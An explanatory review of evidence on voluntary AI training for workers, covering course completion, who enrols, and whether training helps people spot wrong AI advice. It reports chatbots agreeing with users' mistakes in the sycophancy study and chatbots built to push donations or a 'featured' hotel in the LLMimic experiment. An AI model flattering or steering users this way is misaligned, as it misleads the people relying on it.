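Companies that sell training to employers also advertise completion rates, but these are weak evidence because the seller chooses which customers and which denominator to report, and can mix optional courses with compulsory ones. Private employers rarely publish their own figures, so the sellers' rates are often the best comparison available for voluntary AI courses inside firms. An employer is safer treating these rates as marketing and counting how many of its own staff finish.

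### How length changes the rate

The British civil service does publish figures, which show how completion varies with the length of a course. In 2023 its annual training drive, One Big Thing, asked staff to do seven hours of learning about data skills. The Civil Service's *One Big Thing 2023* (2024) announced that 212,000 people had done 703,000 hours of learning, an average of just over three hours each. The UK government's *Evaluating One Big Thing 2023* found that 42 per cent of civil servants registered on the official platform. Of those, 82 per cent completed the short opening modules (34 per cent of the whole civil service), but only 23 per cent recorded the full seven hours (about 10 per cent of the whole civil service).

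The next year's one-hour course was on innovation, and 39.2 per cent of eligible civil servants completed it, according to the Cabinet Office's *OBT2024 Evaluation*. The 2025 course covered AI in four 15-minute modules, according to the Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025). But a short format doesn't guarantee a high completion rate. National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training* reported that 13.2 per cent of employees at HMRC, the tax authority, had completed the first part of the One Big Thing training, though more may have done so since.

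Short courses tend to have higher completion rates because they give people fewer chances to leave. Koller and colleagues estimated that in a typical Coursera course, about 92 per cent of the most committed learners stayed for each further hour of lectures. At that rate, 92 per cent would finish a one-hour course, 56 per cent a seven-hour course and 8 per cent a 30-hour course. Actual losses are less regular. Reich found that people were most likely to leave in the first few days, whatever they had intended, and Elements of AI kept about twice as many people as this calculation predicts. The general pattern is still clear, so a 20-minute course with a 90 per cent completion rate may have held people's attention no better than a long course with a rate of 15 per cent.

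Self-paced courses may also lose some people because students are less engaged in them. In *Tepper School Research*, Davis describes a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pennsylvania, which found that offering courses on demand instead of on a fixed schedule increased platforms' revenue but made students less engaged. Workers with unpredictable shifts may have to study on demand.

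### Finishing and learning

What counts as finishing varies. In the Harvard and MIT data, it meant earning a passing grade. In the Indian internship, it meant that the platform recorded 100 per cent progress, and in the teachers' courses, it meant that learners reported completing at least 60 per cent of the assignments. A passing grade is the best of these measures, but it only reflects learning if the questions are hard enough and the learner answers them personally. Fortune (2025) reported on a video of an AI web browser completing what appeared to be a 45-minute Coursera assignment in seconds when given the instruction "Complete the assignment."

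Even honest learners can pass a course's own quizzes without gaining much they can use elsewhere. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees preparing for a robotics competition improved significantly on the quizzes after each unit, but not on two separate tests of AI literacy. The first group had only 13 trainees, so the tests could have missed a real improvement. Another likely reason is that quizzes cover material people have just read, whereas a general test requires them to recognise the same idea in an unfamiliar setting. Checking AI outputs at work is harder still, because nobody tells workers when an output needs checking. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied educators whose self-paced course had taught them to evaluate AI responses. These educators repeatedly tested and refined only 14 per cent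 of the chatbots they built.

People who leave a course early may still have learned something, so a completion rate can understate what the course achieved as well as overstate it. An employer that tests staff before and after a course should therefore include those who left after the first module.

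## Who gets and takes AI training at work?

Optional AI courses attract people who have never used AI. In a very large survey of US public servants, about half had never tried generative AI before their first course. This only partly departs from the older pattern, because the older studies measured schooling, pay and occupation, not prior AI use. A course can attract many AI beginners and still leave out most cleaners and kitchen assistants.

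A gap in training can arise because employers offer courses to only some workers, or because some workers turn them down. Survey data that record only whether people have been trained can't separate these causes. Suppose a city offers an AI course to 80 of its 100 office staff and 40 of its 100 depot staff, and half of those invited in each group accept. Forty office workers and 20 depot workers are then trained, although the two groups were equally willing. Many people use AI without training, so the untrained include heavy users as well as people who have never opened a chatbot.

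### Who is offered training

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2024) surveyed 445 senior officials in US federal, state and local government in June 2024. Twenty-eight per cent of them, and 39 per cent of those in local agencies, said AI training was never offered. Senior officials may not know what training their junior staff can take. Several states have since opened free AI courses to their whole workforce, so the share of government workers offered no AI training has probably fallen.

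Access to training may be getting worse for workers more generally. PwC's *Companies risk losing their most AI-savvy employees while leaving majority behind* (2026), a press release from another large consulting firm, warns that access to learning and development is falling while AI use accelerates, and that most workers risk being left behind. PwC sells advice on managing workforces, so it has an interest in employers worrying about this. Its warning also covers all learning and development, so a firm could cut its management courses and add an AI course in the same year, and its staff would still report less access to training.

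Governments can fund training that employers don't provide, but by 2023 few had targeted their funding at ordinary users of AI. That year, the OECD sent a questionnaire to its member and partner countries. Of the 21 that replied, seven funded programmes in general AI literacy and nine funded programmes to train AI professionals, according to the OECD's *Training Supply for the Green and AI Transitions*. Fifteen offered workers and jobseekers money they could spend on AI training, and ten gave employers subsidies or tax deductions for training, but none reserved any of this support for AI training.

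Workers with a general training grant have to realise for themselves that an AI course would be useful, which favours people who already know something about AI. Career guidance could help the others, but only five of the 21 countries included it in their AI policies.

Some of the programmes aimed more widely. Singapore directed one at adults with low skills and little education whose jobs AI was likely to affect, and Austria planned 3,500 workshops on basic digital skills, including AI, across all its municipalities in 2024. In 2020 Hungary set up an online "AI challenge" that takes two to three hours and aimed to reach 100,000 people, or 1 per cent of the population. The OECD reports that 300,000 Hungarian speakers completed it in the 2022–23 school year, but we can't tell from this figure how many of them had jobs or what those jobs were.

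Firm size also affects who is offered training. The OECD notes that larger firms are more likely to have a training strategy and managers whose job is to assess what staff need to learn. Free public courses remove the fee for smaller firms, but a business with six employees still has to work without one of them during the course.

### The InnovateUS survey

InnovateUS is an American non-profit that gives public servants free online courses and workshops. It has trained more than 250,000 people, according to Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, an October 2026 article by Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu, who studied the organisation's learners. The total also includes people who took courses in data analysis and human-centred design, so fewer have probably studied AI.

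The same month, InnovateUS published findings from questionnaires that learners filled in before and after its courses. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) gives totals of 106,300 pre-course and 67,002 post-course questionnaires between June 2024 and May 2026. Fifty-one per cent of respondents had never used generative AI before their first course, and another 14 per cent had tried it privately but never at work, so only about 35 per cent had used it in their jobs.

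Of the questionnaire respondents who weren't using AI, 28 per cent said this was because it didn't apply to their role, 23 per cent because they didn't know how to use it, and 19 per cent because they weren't sure whether they were allowed to. A course can teach people how to use AI, but those unsure about permission need only a clear message from their employer, which many public agencies may not be ready to send. Blake cites Gallup figures showing that 37 per cent of public sector organisations had a defined AI strategy at the end of 2025, compared with 53 per cent in the private sector.

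Whether AI applies to someone's role is harder to judge. A road repair worker who says it doesn't may be right, while a benefits clerk who says the same may not have seen a relevant example. McCue (2026), in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use*, reports that the less experienced learners knew of few uses beyond writing reports and summarising files. Many people still signed up for a course on a tool they considered irrelevant to their work, perhaps out of curiosity or because a manager expected them to attend.

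Blake concludes from these answers that the obstacles are a lack of awareness, skill and clear rules, not the cultural resistance often assumed. The survey can't rule out resistance, because someone who dislikes AI on principle is unlikely to take an optional course on it, and so is unlikely to be asked. The answers show what had held back people who were by then willing to learn.

### Beginners compared with the whole workforce

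Most US government employees had not used AI at work in late 2024, so a course full of beginners is not surprising. *Eagle Hill Finds 61% of Government Employees Are not Using AI*, in Digital IT News, reports a survey by the consultancy Eagle Hill in which 61 per cent of government employees said they never used AI at work. A survey developed by Oliver Giesecke at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, found that one in four public employees had used generative AI for work, so about 75 per cent had not. The InnovateUS figure of 65 per cent falls between the two.

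The General Services Administration, the federal agency that manages government buildings and purchasing, found a similar pattern in its usage records. During the period it examined, about 65 per cent of employees never used the AI chat tool it had built for them. Some of them may have used other AI tools, so the figure doesn't show how many had never used AI.

InnovateUS therefore seems to have drawn inexperienced people roughly in proportion to their numbers, which is better than the older evidence would suggest. If the courses had attracted mainly enthusiasts, the learners would have been much more experienced than their colleagues, just as Harvard and MIT's online learners came from much better-educated neighbourhoods than other Americans.

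The comparison may understate how well the courses reached beginners, because the InnovateUS responses run to May 2026 and AI use was spreading. In February 2026, ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, announced a survey in which more than 70 per cent of public servants used AI. The survey, which Google sponsored, covered 3,335 people in ten countries, so it can't show how many American public servants were still beginners. If their share had fallen well below 65 per cent over the two years, beginners were overrepresented in the courses. That would be unsurprising, because introductory courses have little to offer someone who already uses AI every day.

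None of this shows that the courses reached people with little schooling or junior jobs. A government lawyer and a school caretaker who have never used a chatbot both count as beginners. If the lawyers enrolled and the caretakers didn't, the survey could still find that half the learners were new to AI, and the gap by education would be as wide as in the OECD's figures for job-related training. The survey is strong evidence about the "least prepared" if that means people with no experience of AI, but weak evidence if it means people with little schooling or junior jobs.

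### How optional the courses were

The survey, which continued until May 2026, probably includes some learners who had to take the course. In February the mayor of Washington, DC made an InnovateUS course compulsory for all the city's employees and contractors (InnovateUS, 2026). The course was free and self-paced, but staff had to finish it within 90 days of being notified. Blake describes the data as voluntary, which may mean only that learners could skip the questionnaire.

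InnovateUS had trained 32,981 people in Washington by October 2026, but this group couldn't account for all the beginners. Even if everyone in it had answered the questionnaire, which is very unlikely, and 70 per cent of them had never used generative AI, beginners would still make up about 42 per cent of the other respondents.

Indiana offered a Microsoft chatbot to all state employees, and only those who wanted to use it had to complete training first, according to Government Technology's *Indiana Rolls Out GenAI for All State Staff — and Leadership*. The article reports quick uptake among people who wanted the chatbot. It doesn't identify the course, but some of these employees may be among the about 29,000 people InnovateUS has trained in Indiana. The Georgia Technology Authority offers state employees InnovateUS courses as professional development and also plans to add AI modules to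 their mandatory cybersecurity training.

Indiana's condition gives people a practical reason to take a course and ensures that those who get the official chatbot have had some instruction. It doesn't reach employees who don't want the chatbot. They may still have to act on documents that colleagues wrote with it, and so may need to spot its errors.

Washington could use its personnel records to see which employees don't take an optional course. It could compare any employees who took the course before February 2026 with those who took it only after the mayor required it. If the early group had higher job grades and more schooling, that would be direct evidence that voluntary AI training repeats the older pattern.

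### Confidence after the course

After the courses, learners said they could better imagine practical uses for AI, and beginners reported especially clear improvements. Blake calls the improvements notable but gives no figures. The questionnaires covered how people intended to use AI, not what they later did at work, which InnovateUS acknowledges as a limitation. Rainie and Porumbescu write in Reboot Democracy that they can't tell from training alone whether learning turns into judgement.

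There were about 39,000 fewer questionnaires after the courses than before them. The later total was 63 per cent of the earlier one, but this isn't a completion rate, because some people finish a course and ignore the form. The missing responses could still skew the results. If beginners found the course hard and left, the later answers would come mostly from people who had coped with it.

The effect could be large. If no one answered either questionnaire more than once, and everyone who answered the later one had also answered the earlier one, about 54,200 of those who answered the earlier one would have been beginners. The share of beginners among those who answered after the course would then be between 22 per cent, if everyone who skipped the later questionnaire was a beginner, and 81 per cent, if none of them were. The true share is presumably well inside that range, and InnovateUS could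 narrow the range by linking each learner's two questionnaires and reporting how many beginners answered both.

InnovateUS was also reporting on its own courses. That gives little reason to doubt its count of beginners, since an organisation that wanted to look good could as easily have claimed advanced learners. The gains call for more caution, because people tend to rate a free course generously just after finishing it.

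### New York's pilot

New York State's pilot combined training from InnovateUS with access to AI Pro, an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini model, for more than 1,200 employees in eight agencies. Their jobs were in areas including administration, communications, policy, law, operations and technology, according to Government Technology's *After Pilot, NYS Expands Staff AI Training to Over 100,000*. Forty-one per cent of them had never used generative AI, and 87 per cent had received no training in it.

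These two figures also imply that at least 46 per cent of the participants had used generative AI without any training before the state's pilot. Since 41 per cent had never used it, 59 per cent had, and at most 13 per cent of the participants were users with training.

By the end, participants had entered 170,000 prompts, or about 140 each. Ninety per cent said they understood AI better, 75 per cent said the tool saved them time, and confidence in using AI had risen by 36 per cent. The last figure presumably means that people's average rating of their own confidence rose by 36 per cent, for example from 2.5 to 3.4 out of 5, not that 36 per cent of people became confident.

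The pilot can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of practice, since someone who uses an assistant 140 times will probably feel more confident with or without a lesson. It is also unclear how the agencies picked the participants. If they asked for volunteers, 41 per cent is an encouraging share of beginners, but if managers deliberately chose a mixed group, the figure reflects their choices rather than the course's appeal.

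New York has since extended the tool and the training to its whole workforce of more than 100,000. StateScoop's *New York scales up AI tool, training resources to entire state government* reports that the state will offer the training to all employees, but that agencies choosing to use AI Pro must complete training in responsible AI use. Employees of those agencies may therefore have no choice about taking it. If InnovateUS surveys these learners too, its future figures will be a worse measure of voluntary training than its current ones.

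### People who use AI without training

In an Eagle Hill survey of government employees, 61 per cent of those who used AI at work had taught themselves, and 29 per cent had learned through workplace training. Since 39 per cent of all employees surveyed used AI, about 24 in every 100 were self-taught users, about 11 had learned through workplace training and 61 didn't use AI.

Teaching yourself isn't necessarily worse. A person who has used a chatbot daily for a year has probably seen it make more mistakes than a 20-minute course could show. But self-taught users learn only from the mistakes they notice, and they may never learn rules unrelated to output quality, such as what personal information they may enter.

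Reboot Democracy describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no AI training and used ChatGPT for help with a court report. The worker entered confidential details about the family and didn't notice that ChatGPT's text understated signs of danger to the child. Training might have stopped the worker from entering the details, since the rule against doing so is easy to learn. It is less certain that a general AI course would have helped the worker notice the understatement, because that would have taken careful reading and knowledge of child protection.

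Self-taught users matter more for oversight than the training figures suggest. Someone who has used a chatbot untrained for a year may have produced hundreds of AI outputs for others to rely on, while a complete beginner has produced none. Courses advertised as introductions could easily miss self-taught users, who have reason to think they are past that stage. InnovateUS did attract some, since about a third of its learners had already used generative AI at work, but its published figures don't show how many of those had been trained before.

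People who already have an AI tool may not ask for training in checking its outputs. In GSA's survey of its staff, a third chose inaccurate content as a barrier to using the agency's chat tool more, and a third chose poor output quality. Staff were most interested in training on practical applications, such as coding, and on guidelines for using the tool. Practical training can include checking, but a course built around staff requests could mostly teach people how to get more out of the tool.

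### Differences between groups of workers

The evidence on which groups miss out on AI training is mostly descriptive. The fullest British account, *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK* (Ameen, 2026), draws on 23 workshops with people from nearly 150 organisations, ten case studies and a survey. It reports that training is often designed for people with a desktop computer and an uninterrupted hour, which doesn't suit those who have only a phone or who have caring duties. Older workers may find courses too fast and full of jargon, and may not want to ask questions in front of more experienced colleagues. Disabled learners encounter platforms that lack basic accessibility features.

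Many younger workers are good with digital tools in general but unsure how to use AI responsibly in a job, and Ameen argues that they need structured training from their employers. Age therefore may not predict preparedness in a simple way.

Ameen also finds that providers often market AI training to people who already feel confident with technology. This fits the older research, which argues that producers build open courses for people who are already well educated. It may also help explain the InnovateUS results, because InnovateUS makes its courses for public servants, and people who work in public service lead them. A clerk who would ignore a technology company's course might try one clearly meant for people in government. This explanation is untested, since nobody offered the same staff both kinds of course.

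These findings come from workshops with training providers, employers, policymakers and AI specialists, who mostly described other people's difficulties. The workshops are useful for identifying possible problems, but they can't show how often each group trains or what share of low-paid workers miss out because they lack devices.

The survey's sample was small and unusual. Ameen recruited 536 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks, and more than three-quarters were business owners or senior managers. Ninety-seven per cent said their organisation used AI, so the survey included almost no firms that had not started using it, where staff may have the least access to training. Although 90 per cent of respondents came from micro, small or medium-sized organisations, the survey gives little idea of how training differs between a firm of five people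 and one of 5,000.

Forty-two per cent of these respondents named cost as a barrier to AI training, compared with 13 per cent of the adults in the OECD's survey who had met an obstacle to training in general. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since the OECD asked for the main obstacle and Ameen's respondents evidently could choose several. But part of it may be real, because employers notice the price of a course while workers notice the time it takes. An employer that assumes a free course removes the main barrier for workers may be mistaking its own barrier for theirs.

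The few figures comparing women and men concern AI use more than training. In Eagle Hill's survey, 66 per cent of women in government didn't use AI at work, compared with 61 per cent of all employees. If half the respondents were women, the figure for men would have been about 56 per cent. Ameen attributes women's lower engagement to fewer earlier chances to build digital skills, a lack of confidence and a shortage of trainers with similar backgrounds. But judging by Coursera's completion figures for generative AI courses, women who enrol seem to persist. Either these women are unusually determined, or the obstacles Ameen describes mainly keep women from enrolling.

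## Does AI training make people better at catching AI errors?

Some AI training makes people handle AI outputs more carefully, but there is little evidence that short, general courses make them better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Training often raises people's confidence and their scores on questions about the course material. The benefits have been smaller and less consistent when experimenters gave people wrong AI advice after training. The trained group rejected more good advice in one experiment and accepted more bad advice in another.

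A course can lead people to catch more errors without improving their judgement. Suppose an AI assistant drafts 100 letters, 10 of which contain a wrong deadline. Before a course, a clerk holds back 4 of the 10 wrong letters and 9 of the 90 correct ones. After it, the clerk holds back 6 wrong letters and 27 correct ones. The clerk catches more errors only by distrusting all the letters more, and the share of held letters that contain an error falls from about one in three to fewer than one in five.

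Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. By that definition, lower trust in AI after a course isn't evidence of better checking. A fair test has to include both wrong and correct outputs and count how often people accept each.

### Feeling better informed

Few experiments have assigned AI training at random. One that did is *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), which tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Some read a basic introduction to ChatGPT. The others spent about four minutes on a longer text that also explained how it works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely.

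On a four-point scale, students who read the longer text rated themselves better informed than the other group about how ChatGPT works (3.37 against 2.77) and how to use it wisely (3.42 against 2.77). The difference was smallest for its limitations and risks (2.95 against 2.77), the topic that matters most for catching errors, and could easily be due to chance.

People's self-ratings may also be poor predictors of their performance. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, asked 116 French pupils about their attitudes to AI and their familiarity with it, then had them solve science problems with a chatbot. The pupils' answers had almost no correlation with their scores (0.01). Nobody had validated the questionnaire for pupils of that age, so a better one might predict scores more accurately.

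People's satisfaction with an AI tool is also a poor guide to whether they can catch its errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people chose a car using either a conventional search engine or one based on a language model. People preferred the one based on a language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Similarly, the confidence gains that InnovateUS reported after its courses may not mean that participants became better at catching errors.

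### Why confidence can rise without skill

People judge how well they have done partly by the result. This works reasonably well without AI, because someone who doesn't understand housing law tends to write a poor letter about it. But a letter written with AI reads well whether or not the writer understands the law. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) argues that AI improves people's output much faster than their understanding, and that people then rate themselves by that output.

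The most direct evidence comes from two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, summarised by Koch, in which 246 and 452 people solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first experiment, participants who used a language model scored about 3 points above a baseline for people without one, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves most, but with AI this difference shrank or disappeared, so people at every skill level tended to overrate their work.

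According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, participants who knew more about AI overestimated themselves more than novices did. This counts against the assumption that knowing more about AI makes people more modest about the work they do with it. It doesn't show that AI courses cause overconfidence, because people who already know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways.

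The way chatbots write can also raise confidence. In experiments with 301 people, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence the AI expressed, even after they stopped using it. Telling people immediately whether they were right reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

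AI advice can greatly reduce people's accuracy when the AI is usually wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study that deliberately used a model that failed on most of the questions. Without AI, people answered 27 per cent correctly and said they didn't know 44 per cent of the time. With it, the figures fell to 9 and 3 per cent. Paying people for accuracy raised these figures only to 16 and 8 per cent. A model this unreliable does not represent the tools most employers buy well, but the small effect of payment suggests that carelessness was not the main problem.

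Confidence doesn't always harm oversight. In a survey of 319 people who used AI in office and professional work, also reviewed by Koch, those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically, while those more confident in their own abilities reported putting more effort into evaluating its outputs. An employer therefore needs to know what a course has made people confident about, because they may check more if they are confident in their knowledge of the appeals rules and less if they are confident in their prompts.

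### AI literacy scores

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured AI literacy by self-ratings but also looked at behaviour. They built LLMimic, a game in which players take the part of a language model during its training. Players predict the next word in a text, imitate sample answers and choose which of two answers would earn a higher reward. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play LLMimic or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

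LLMimic players then rated their AI literacy at 55.22 on average, against 51.44 in the video group. The scale had ten questions, each scored up to seven, so the difference was a little under 0.4 points per question. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it shows only that players felt more capable.

Each participant then talked to one of three versions of a chatbot, which asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without giving a cause, or steered them towards a "featured" hotel. Across the three versions, LLMimic players had 42 per cent lower odds than the video group of doing what the chatbot wanted. If half of the video group had given in, about 37 per cent of the players would have. The true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 65 per cent.

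Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the players' resistance doesn't seem to have come from greater general distrust. But resisting persuasion isn't the same as catching an error. Someone who declines to give to Save the Children hasn't spotted a mistake, and the featured hotel may have been a good choice. Players gave in less often in the charity and hotel conversations too, so the game may have made them harder to influence without making them better at judging when they should be.

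Fan and colleagues point out that among the people who paid, players gave more to the charity than the video group did (an average of $71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). This is consistent with better judgement, but the comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the people who paid after playing the game may have differed from those who paid after watching the video.

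Tests with right and wrong answers avoid the problem of self-rating, but they can measure the wrong knowledge. The American trainees described earlier, a mix of Navy personnel and community college recruits in the first of two groups, improved on their course quizzes but not on AI literacy tests. According to *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, the quiz after each unit repeated the questions from the quiz before the unit, so trainees could improve by remembering the questions.

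The literacy test also had weak questions. The researchers removed one on which trainees did worse after the course. Many had answered that the main danger of an AI system nobody can inspect is that people will trust its decisions without question. This was scored as wrong, but it is a defensible answer from an oversight perspective.

The researchers also asked trainees about realistic situations, such as what happens to a system that predicts landing gear failures when engineers' repair reports are vague. Scores on these questions matched performance on two of three practical tasks better than literacy test scores did, though only ten people had complete results. Trainees answered the questions only after the course, so the results don't show whether it improved their answers. The course also left out its unit on language models, so the study is weak evidence about training people to check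 a chatbot's drafts.

### Wrong advice after training

An early experiment suggested that training people to use AI could make them rely on it more when it was wrong. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4 alone, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. One task was a business case chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. The share of consultants who reached the correct answer was about 84 per cent without AI, 70 per cent with GPT-4 alone, and 60 per cent with GPT-4 and the overview.

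This experiment did randomise the training, so the overview plausibly caused the extra errors. It taught prompting, which may have encouraged consultants to put more effort into using the tool and less into solving the problem. However, the experiment tested only one brief lesson on one case, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The result is a reason to doubt that courses in using AI will also teach people to check its outputs, but it provides little evidence about courses that teach checking directly.

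The text in the Estonian experiment covered ChatGPT's limitations. After reading it, each student solved eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT recommendation beside it. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

| | Longer text | Basic introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the difference in the second is statistically significant. Out of eight puzzles, readers of the longer text rejected about 0.3 more wrong recommendations than the other group and about 0.7 more correct ones. Overall, they made the right decision about ChatGPT's advice on 4.6 puzzles, compared with 5.0 for the other group.

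With only 36 students, the experiment can't rule out a useful effect. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the text could have reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by as much as 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as 13. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced overreliance. Those experiments used simulated AI systems rather than ChatGPT, and people may respond differently to a chatbot that gives fluent explanations.

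Students who rejected wrong advice often didn't find the correct answer. Across both groups, they turned down a wrong recommendation 69 times and found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. A clerk who suspects a deadline is wrong can look up the rules, which is easier than solving a puzzle, but without access to the rules the clerk would be in much the same position as the students.

### The trial of AI-trained physicians

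The best-known recent trial tested people with far more training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate outputs critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, along with conventional medical sources.

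The researchers inserted deliberate errors into ChatGPT's recommendations on three of the six cases for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those who received error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The physicians given errors had a correct leading diagnosis in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent for the others.

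About 70 per cent of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The group averages include those who did not, so they probably understate the harm the planted errors did to those who read them. The participants were qualified doctors with 20 hours of AI training, many times more than the shortest public courses provide, and they knew they could ignore ChatGPT's recommendations.

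However, the trial randomised only the errors. Every physician had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or 30. The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after the course, but not whether the course made them less vulnerable. A related Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation because all 60 participants received training first.

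Comparing the trained physicians with untrained people from another trial can't isolate the effect of the course. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students, found that misleading AI explanations made the students less accurate, while correct ones gave them no significant benefit. These students differ from the physicians in much more than AI training, and the two trials used different cases. Measuring the effect of the course would take a four-group trial in which trained and untrained physicians received either sound or flawed advice.

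After a lecture on AI's limitations, students also had trouble judging its influence on them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 American medical students such a lecture, then asked them to rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot improved the rankings of 65 students and worsened those of 26. Both groups said it had influenced them more than the remaining students did, so how influenced students felt didn't indicate whether the chatbot had helped them. Since every student was meant to have the lecture, this study can't show what the lecture changed either.

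### Warnings and general explanations

Warnings are the cheapest form of training, but the evidence that they work is weak. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the chatbot's standard warning in a randomised trial. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, medical students who saw the warning took the chatbot's diagnostic advice about as often as those who didn't. In another experiment in the review, warnings and similar measures made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

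Stronger encouragement to be suspicious can make people perform worse. Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify geometric shapes with advice from an AI that became less reliable during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from TRR 318, the German research centre where they work. Puppart and Aru, however, cite an experiment in which reminders to verify an AI's answers made people less likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject good advice.

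A general explanation of how AI works gives people more information than a warning, but it likewise shows them that some outputs will be wrong without helping them work out which. The Estonian students responded by rejecting more outputs, both correct and incorrect, but mostly correct ones. A reminder to verify may work better because it gives people something specific to do.

### Teaching where a tool fails

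Telling people which tasks a tool fails on looks more promising, because it can show them which outputs to doubt. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues review, people received descriptions of where an AI system tended to go wrong. They became better at identifying its errors and at relying on it appropriately in three kinds of task.

People may learn a language model's failure patterns without getting better results. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people these patterns. The lessons helped them predict when the model was likely to be wrong, but the study didn't show that person and model were more accurate together. One likely reason is that people still have to correct the errors they predict, so someone who knows that a model is bad at arithmetic must still work out the right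 total.

Somebody also has to find the patterns in AI errors. Stringham and colleagues showed that these patterns exist and that they cover groups of questions large enough to be worth teaching. But a public course for millions of people can't describe how each employer's tool fails on that employer's documents. A firm could compile a list for its own staff from the mistakes they report, and would have to revise it whenever it changed the tool.

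### Practice and feedback

The French school study provides the clearest evidence that a short course can change how people deal with weak outputs. The pupils, aged 13 to 15, attended a two-hour workshop where they discussed common problems in chatbot answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory response, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out important information, so they tended to produce incomplete answers.

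Workshop pupils accepted 51.5 per cent of the vague prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent among pupils who hadn't attended. Both groups accepted good prompts at similar rates (74.4 per cent for workshop pupils and 79.2 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance). After accepting a vague prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Unlike the Estonian students, they seem to have become more selective rather than just more suspicious.

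Pupils who attended the workshop did modestly better in their final work, scoring 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3 for those who didn't. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test, which would make the workshop look more effective than it was if those pupils were weaker. The workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources, so the study is better evidence about noticing an inadequate answer than about finding a false statement in a convincing one.

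Training in prompting can improve AI outputs. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people complete survival ranking tasks, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, even when the users are wrong. Prompting training made the assistant less likely to repeat people's mistaken rankings, but errors still spread through the conversation. Getting better advice is valuable, but it differs from recognising bad advice. A worker reviewing a colleague's AI-written report has to find errors in text that someone else prompted.

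Feedback helps people learn how reliable a tool is. In an experiment described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people received advice from a language model and then saw the correct answers. Over a few rounds, they adjusted their reliance to match the model's accuracy, which reduced overreliance on a bad model without making them reject a good one.

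People who match their trust to a tool's average accuracy still have the harder task of finding its individual errors. Someone who learns that an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time has good reason to trust it in general, but may then accept the other 5 per cent of its answers as well. Ordinary work also provides little feedback on errors. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and a council may learn that a letter gave the wrong deadline only if the tenant complains. A course can provide this feedback by using old cases with known errors.

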